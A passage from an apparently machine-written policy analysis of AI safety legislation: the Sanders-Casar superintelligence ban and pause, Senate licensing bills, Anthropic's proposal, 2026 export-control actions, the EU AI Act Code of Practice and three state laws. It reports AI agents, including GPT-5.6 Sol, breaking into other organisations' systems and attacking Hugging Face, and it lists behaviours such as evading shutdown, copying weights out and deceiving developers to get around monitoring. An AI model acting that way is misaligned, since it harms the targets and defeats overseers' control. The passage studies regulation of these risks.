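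#### Precursors and the pause

A ban that took effect only when a superintelligence existed would be useless if the system were already beyond control. The bill therefore also restricts less capable systems that show warning signs. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report on the draft, lists four of these:

- evading commands to shut down;
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks;
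- improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves.

Casar told reporters that the last of these was critical, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If AI systems did the research themselves, a company could move from a permitted model to a prohibited one before regulators could react.

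The bill would also impose a temporary pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The head of the new department would adjust the bill's threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train) a covered system, and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released.

The Standard's account mentions no exception for repairs. Without one, a developer that found a dangerous fault in a model already on the market could withdraw the model but not retrain it to fix the fault. This would be an odd result for a safety law, and legislators could easily avoid it by exempting changes that a regulator had approved.

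#### A new department

The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with an expert advisory board. The department would write the safety rules and monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence. After the pause, companies would need its authorisation to develop such systems and its approval to deploy them, so the bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a licensing system for models below that level. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, the department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

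If somebody built a superintelligence despite the ban, the department would supervise its destruction, which in practice would mean deleting every copy of the model's weights. Officials could do that only if they knew where all the copies were and the system had not yet escaped and copied itself elsewhere, so this power is useful mainly for violations that inspectors discover early.

#### Penalties

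The penalties are severe because the bill has to deter people from attempting something that the state might be unable to reverse.

- Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.
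- Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they violate certain provisions recklessly. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
- Other employees face a 10-year ban from working in the AI industry.

Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A recklessness standard matters because developers cannot know exactly what a training run will produce. If prosecutors had to prove that executives intended to build a superintelligence, the executives could reply that the result had surprised them. Under a recklessness standard, proving that they knew of the danger and went ahead could be enough. The standard could also deter lawful research that comes close to what is banned, particularly while nobody knows exactly what the ban covers.

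### Could the ban cover existing models?

One objection is that the definition might apply to products people already use. The change from "match" to "exceeds" makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The published descriptions do not specify which humans AI should be compared with. Some current models might exceed an average adult in most kinds of desk work, but probably not the best expert in each field. There is also no agreed list of domains from which to calculate "most".

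The restrictions on precursors are a more immediate problem for the companies. Breaking into other organisations' systems without authorisation is on the list of warning signs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all confirmed that their models have done this. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was on general release when the sponsors introduced the bill. If a single incident during testing is enough to trigger the restrictions, they would cover several leading models.

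Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The sponsors plan for the department, advised by scientists, to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model would not necessarily have to be withdrawn. But a model needs largely the same skills to attack a computer system as to defend one, as Hugging Face found when safety filters prevented American models from analysing the break-in. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by specifying the human standard against which models are compared and the tests that count as proof of a precursor.

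### When would the pause end?

The pause has no fixed end date and would last until the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Government departments almost always have vacancies, so companies could reasonably ask what "fully staffed" means. A president could prolong the pause by delaying appointments, or shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules. The pause could therefore end before anyone had learned to control the systems.

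Sanders rejects calls for a gentler approach, saying that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just ease off the accelerator. The sponsors see the pause as the time needed to set up a regulator that does not yet exist. Tying the end of the pause to a condition instead of a deadline has some merit. A six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023 could run out before officials had written any rules, and companies would have good reason to wait. Under the Act they could not resume until the department was working, so they would have an interest in helping to set it up. A deadline that only Congress could extend is a possible compromise, though it would again give opponents a reason to delay.

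The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, objects to the whole approach, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. This objection is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban, because the pause would stop work on useful models far below superintelligence. People could keep using the models already on the market, but they would have to wait for improvements, and the wait would grow with every month that the department was late. According to Common Dreams, Sanders dismissed the charge of alarmism and said that being "asleep at the wheel" would be worse.

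Some people inside the industry agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, also supported it and considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Los Angeles Times report does not indicate how many of their colleagues share their fear.

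According to the report, the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and both versions went to committee. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, urged her party to make the pause and the ban its top priority on the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors will have to introduce the bill again, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. It would also need President Trump's signature or, if he vetoed it, a two-thirds majority in each house. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

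## The case for licensing powerful systems before release

The Sanders and Casar bill would require developers to get a federal department's approval for their most advanced models below the level of its ban. Many people who reject a ban support this kind of approval. A licensing rule forbids developing or releasing a system until a public authority has approved it. Work can continue if the developer produces enough evidence of safety, but the authority can also refuse, which it could not do if developers only had to report test results.

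Supporters argue that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. A company that has spent heavily on a model and expects a rival to release first has an incentive to read doubtful test results favourably. OpenAI's staff may have made an honest mistake when they let the hacking tests continue after the June alert, but nobody outside the company could have corrected it. Release can also be irreversible, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall the copies.

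### How a licence would work

Lawmakers designing a licensing system must first decide who has to apply. Most proposals select developers by training compute, and some add a minimum revenue. The developer might have to apply before training a model, before using it inside the company, or before releasing it. It would submit test results and a description of its safeguards, and officials could run their own tests. They would then approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on which customers may use it. After a refusal, the developer could fix the problem and reapply, or appeal. In many designs, the authority could also revoke a licence if new dangers were discovered.

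Advocates point to medicines and aircraft, which routinely need approval before release. An American drug company needs the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people. To get approval to sell the drug, it must show through trials that the drug is safe and effective. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an airliner before airlines can fly it, and can ground the whole fleet later. In both industries the company has to show that its product is safe, and the regulator can block the product before anyone is injured.

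A licence for release is like permission to sell a drug, and a licence for internal deployment is like permission to begin human trials. Most AI proposals include only a check before release. Such a check would not have covered the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The comparison with drugs and aircraft is weaker on evidence. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with those who did not, and doctors broadly agree on which outcomes count. Aircraft certification draws on decades of engineering and crash investigations. There is no comparable test for whether an AI model will stay under control. Officials could test fairly reliably today whether a model can break into computers, but much less reliably whether it would do so against its developer's wishes.

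### From Altman's testimony to two Senate bills

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Loss of control was thus part of the first prominent licensing proposal of the period, although Altman did not say where the threshold should lie.

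Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies set out the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that abilities spread quickly from one developer to others. They wanted governments to begin with safety standards, registration and reporting, and treated licences as a possible further step for deployment and perhaps for development.

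Senators Blumenthal and Hawley went further in September 2023 with a short framework for legislation. An independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The senators did not say what would count as sophisticated, how long the body could take to decide or on what grounds it could refuse a licence.

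A later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, filled in many of these details. Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, introduced it with four co-sponsors from both parties. Hawley and Blumenthal followed with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938.

| | S. 5616 (December 2024) | S. 2938 (September 2025) |
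|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 training operations, accessible to US users, and either general-purpose or built for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Agency | New AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department | Evaluation programme in the Energy Department |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber only | Loss of control, deception of operators, use as a weapon by adversaries, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, competition and labour markets |
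| Developer's duties | Follow standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity; run the office's evaluation; notify the office and send it the results before release | Take part in the programme; hand over code, training data, weights and other details on request |
| Power to stop a release | The office may prohibit it after a review of up to 90 days | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
| Challenging a decision | Written to include an explanation, a second review and an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | No procedure |
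| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |

#### S. 5616: a power to prohibit

Under Romney's bill, the office would first have estimated what a person could do towards, for example, building a biological weapon without an advanced model. Developers would then have used the office's evaluation to measure how much their model added to that baseline. Officials could have prohibited the release if they found that the safeguards left too great a risk to national security. This method avoids counting information that anyone can find in a library against a model, but it depends on a baseline estimate that experts could easily dispute.

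The bill stopped short of full licensing. It required developers to notify the office, but the office could choose whether to conduct a review, and the bill forbade only the release of models that the office had prohibited. It did not expressly make developers wait for a decision, though the Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. Release was therefore allowed by default, whereas a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

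The bill would have done little about loss of control. It barred officials from requiring tests for anything beyond the five listed risks. They could have examined whether a model was good at hacking, but not whether it tended to ignore instructions or evade monitoring. The bill's only provision for other risks was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after Romney introduced it.

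#### S. 2938: a duty to be tested

Hawley and Blumenthal put loss of control first in their list of incidents the Energy Department would test for. The department would use teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, outside assessors. It would give each developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them.

The department could not, however, refuse a model because of its test results. A developer whose model had failed every test could still release it if the developer had taken part and handed over the requested material. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals", but under the bill, release depends on cooperation rather than test results.

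The sponsors wanted evidence before permanent rules. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan that included licensing requirements based on the test results. The department would also have to draw up options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first makes sense while nobody knows which tests predict a loss of control, but it would let developers sell the most dangerous models in the meantime.

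Even so, the bill handles internal models better than Romney's in one respect. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a large training run, so officials could arguably demand information about a model long before its release. They still could not stop the company from using the model internally. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to committee.

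### Anthropic asks for a power to block

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, proposed in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, including Anthropic's own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Eight days before Anthropic's proposal, OpenAI had published a plan in which an outside evaluator could not block anything, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

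The detailed proposal, by Anthropic (2026), covers companies that build models with more than 10^25 training operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company would publish its own risk assessments and have an independent evaluator examine them. A government agency could then act in any of four situations:

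- the company had not completed or published the required documents;
- the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary qualifications;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the company, bar it from deploying more models until it corrected the violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this to the FAA. It is more like the FAA's power to ground aircraft than its certification of new ones, because a developer would not have to wait for approval before each release.

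Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests several limits on them. One would require the agency to go to court, with provisional orders allowed only for imminent catastrophic risks. Another would prevent it from acting on its own view of the danger, so officials who thought a model dangerous could do nothing as long as the company and its evaluator disagreed with them. The choice of evaluator could therefore determine whether the agency can act. Anthropic admits that companies might look for a lenient evaluator and suggests that government rate evaluators and assign them at random in important cases.

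### A voluntary framework and an order to withdraw

The federal government had just chosen a voluntary approach. According to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, people in Washington had been discussing an "FDA for AI" for weeks when Trump signed his executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government.

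The order does not mention loss of control. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition however often it disobeyed its operators. The scheme is also voluntary, so major developers could decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July. An article in Just Security put the objection more strongly, arguing that a safety regime exists to bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". The NYU Stern centre still saw some promise in the order, because it created a government test of dangerous ability, which a compulsory system would need.

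On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export-control law lets the government restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

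Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do after bypassing its safeguards, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. The public cannot tell who was right, because the government disclosed no specific threat.

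On 26 June the US government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). It lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

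The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's future answers do not exist, so a foreign user has only potential access to them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a transfer. The department could have put the models on its control list instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

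Anthropic accepted that government may stop a release but objected to the procedure. In a statement reported in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should have this power as part of a process set out in statute.

### A licence in all but name

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis published in October 2026, Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. His earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the government now sets the standard a powerful model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. No single step amounted to a licence, but after the action against Anthropic, other companies had reason to treat a government request as an order.

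The release of GPT-5.6 is his best evidence. On 26 June OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a wide launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the system involuntary preapproval in June, so this view is not limited to the administration's political opponents.

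Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI described complying as the best way to reach a wider release. The Anthropic case is a weaker example of licensing before release, because the government intervened after Fable was on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the intervention the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and "post-hoc".

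The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing applies only to the section that contains the voluntary framework, and export controls rest on a separate law. The government therefore did not formally break its own order, even if companies that had read it could not have expected what followed.

Compared with Romney's bill, the informal system lacks three protections.

- Criteria: Under S. 5616, officials would have used standard scoring rules and sent them to Congress. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share models with foreign governments.
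- Deadlines: The bill gave officials 90 days to complete a review. Anthropic had no way of knowing when the export controls would end, and OpenAI had no legal date by which the government had to decide.
- Appeal: The bill entitled a developer to an explanation, a second review and an appeal. Anthropic said that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, and it negotiated the terms for restoring its models in private.

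These protections matter most when officials might have other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in litigation. Conner points out that under secret rules an administration could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. He offers no evidence that either has happened. S. 5616 would have offered only partial protection, because appeals would have gone to the head of the same department. Conner wants Congress to add public disclosure, access to the courts and a right for Congress to overrule the president. Whether the Constitution would permit compulsory approval at all is a separate question.

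The informal system can act quickly, however. If someone finds a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people use, a 90-day review is too slow. Conner accepts that the executive may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. A statute could allow emergency orders that expire unless a court confirms them, as Anthropic suggests.

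Better procedure would not fix another problem that the summer exposed. A review of hacking skill is not designed to find out whether a model stays within the limits of its task. GPT-5.6 was reportedly approved only days before GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which the reviewers could hardly have foreseen. Licensing will reduce the risk of losing control only if officials test for that risk and look at how developers use models internally.

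### Would licences protect the incumbents?

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues raise a different objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a study of proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that a rule can serve one public aim while damaging another, and that licensing may make AI safer but reduce competition. They also doubt that regulators have the technical means and staff to carry out these proposals.

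Licensing could harm competition in two ways. An application costs much the same whether a developer has ten customers or ten million, so it burdens small companies most. Regulators who know little about a new technology will also probably take advice from the companies that know most about it, and the resulting standards may suit those companies. The June order raised the same worry even though it was voluntary. Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), warned that classified tests and federal decisions could turn into gatekeeping that favours established firms.

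Supporters reply that the thresholds exempt small companies. Few start-ups can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's proposal adds tests of revenue and spending. This is a good answer for now, but under Anthropic's criteria a small company would be exempt even if its model were very dangerous. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will also cover more developers. Both Senate bills would make that threshold hard to adjust, since changing it would need action by Congress.

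Licensing is harder to apply to open models. Both bills count the publication of weights as deployment. Romney's definition of a developer also includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, so a small firm that adapted a large open model could have faced the same evaluation and daily fines as the company that built it. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting minor changes. It would be harder to help open developers meet conditions that apply after release, such as monitoring users or withdrawing the model, because nobody controls the copies.

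Supporters of licensing argue that this is why an open model needs a check before release. But defenders also rely on open models, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the break-in, so a licensing authority that delayed them would have to count the attacks defenders could not investigate as well as those it prevented. Under Romney's bill, officials would compare what attackers could do with and without a model, but would not have to consider what defenders would lose without it.

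Guha and colleagues' doubts about capacity are harder to answer than the point about competition. S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million for its office and allowed it to hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules. That is a small staff to judge models that thousands of engineers build. S. 2938 would use a department that already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but expertise in computing hardware does not qualify it to judge whether AI can be controlled. Daniel Ho of Stanford, one of Guha's co-authors, has said that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update. He wants governments to combine it with reports of what goes wrong afterwards, so that officials can learn from failures that testing missed.

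## The case for mandatory risk assessment, reporting and audits

Reports of the kind Ho wants are central to the laws that legislatures have passed. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to assess their models' risks, write down how they will manage them, and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

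### Why begin with information

The argument starts from the lack of a reliable test for whether a model will stay under control. Without one, governments cannot say where to set a safety limit. A badly chosen limit could stop useful work and still miss the dangerous models, and it would be slow to change if written into a statute.

Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but if legislators wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave them no time to respond. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* called this an "evidence dilemma", in a passage reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for state legislators, *SB 53* (2025).

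Supporters argue that compulsory assessment and reporting make sense while the size of the danger is uncertain. Companies lose some staff time if the danger proves small, but if it proves large, officials hear about it sooner and have the evidence for a stricter law.

The California legislature explained in the findings of SB 53 why it wanted binding rules. The major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA policy database, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Competition probably makes this worse, because a company that publishes an alarming test result looks more dangerous than a rival that ran no test. A law that binds both companies removes that disadvantage.

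Disclosure alone still leaves developers to assess their own work, so many supporters also want outside checks. The law firm Cooley sees a broader shift from documents that developers write about themselves to verification by independent third parties (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)).

### Europe: duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The model's provider (the developer that puts it on the market) can contest this presumption. The European Commission can also designate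 models below the threshold.

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

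The Act mentions loss of control in recital 110, part of its explanatory introduction, but not in its articles. The recital lists "unintended issues of control", a phrase also used in the Bletchley Declaration, and mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles.

#### What the Code of Practice asks of a signatory

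The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks tells a developer little about what to do in practice, so the Code of Practice sets out a procedure. The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the drafting, as Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's mandatory duties.

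Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory deals with loss of control in these steps.

1. Identify the risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must examine, whatever it thinks of their likelihood. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. The signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. Sources it has to consider include the ability to evade human oversight and a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals.
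2. Analyse it. The signatory tests the model and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The tests should bring out the model's full abilities and allow for the possibility that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. A signatory can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
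3. Compare the result with criteria set in advance. The signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It must add a safety margin because the tests may be wrong.
4. Decide. The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withhold or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.
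5. Report. The AI Office receives a report with the reasoning, normally by the time the model goes on sale. After that the signatory keeps monitoring. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

On paper, this is the most thorough treatment of loss of control in any enacted regime. A company must address the subject even if its managers think the danger is far-fetched, and it must consider what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The fourth step also covers development and internal use, which a simple check before release would miss.

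The third step constrains companies least because signatories write their own criteria. Two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply. Officials can read the criteria and object to them, but they have no agreed standard to judge them by. Legislators chose this approach because they lacked such a standard.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider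 if it refuses.

Models already on the market in August 2025 have another year, until August 2027. This exception is less important because developers replace their leading models often.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. It says that in the first year it received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve their practices.

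Dialogue also seems to be the Commission's plan for the period when it can impose sanctions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. It also quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complaining that Europe had met the July attack with "silence". It was a little early to judge enforcement, since OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers 12 days before the Commission gained its powers, but the Commission could already have asked questions in public. The enforcement it has described so far consists of conversations, and outsiders cannot tell whether these have changed what any developer does.

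### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The committee analysis describes it as a "very light-touch approach" and lists what Senator Wiener gave up to meet objections. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. It would also have set the revenue threshold for covered companies at $100 million, rather than the final $500 million, and required those companies to publish their risk assessments of internal models. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

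New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that omits the prohibition and follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

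Illinois went further than either. The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). When Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

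| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with more than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Risk framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same, "in detail" | Same |
| Internal-use assessments | Confidential summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
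| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

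All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

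Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's wording may or may not have covered the July attack, but OpenAI itself has since asked the state to toughen the law.

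#### How disclosure becomes binding

The transparency laws require more than disclosure. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A promise that a company could once drop without consequence is therefore enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

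The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. California and Illinois also bar employers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. California's law expressly lets those employees sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini points out. The RAISE Act contains no protection against retaliation.

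The public will learn much less than the authorities. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records laws in all three states, and developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. The states will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model evaded its monitors could help an attacker. But the California legislature also argued that access to information would increase public trust, and these summaries will give the public little information.

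The deadlines also start at different points, which the table doesn't show. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by investigating until it is certain.

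California's fines are small. The smallest companies subject to all of the state's requirements have annual revenue of just over $500 million, and the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 percent of that. The European maximum for the same company would be at least 15 times as high. California's fines will rarely change a decision about a model worth billions, though bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may have more influence.

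#### What the Illinois auditors will check

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

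An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements on frameworks and reporting. The auditor could find that the developer follows its framework even if the framework is poor. Similarly, a financial audit can confirm that a company's accounts are accurate without showing that the business is sound.

No other American law requires such audits, according to DLA Piper (2026), though Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. If so, Illinois's audit requirement in practice covers the whole country.

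### The FRONTIER Act

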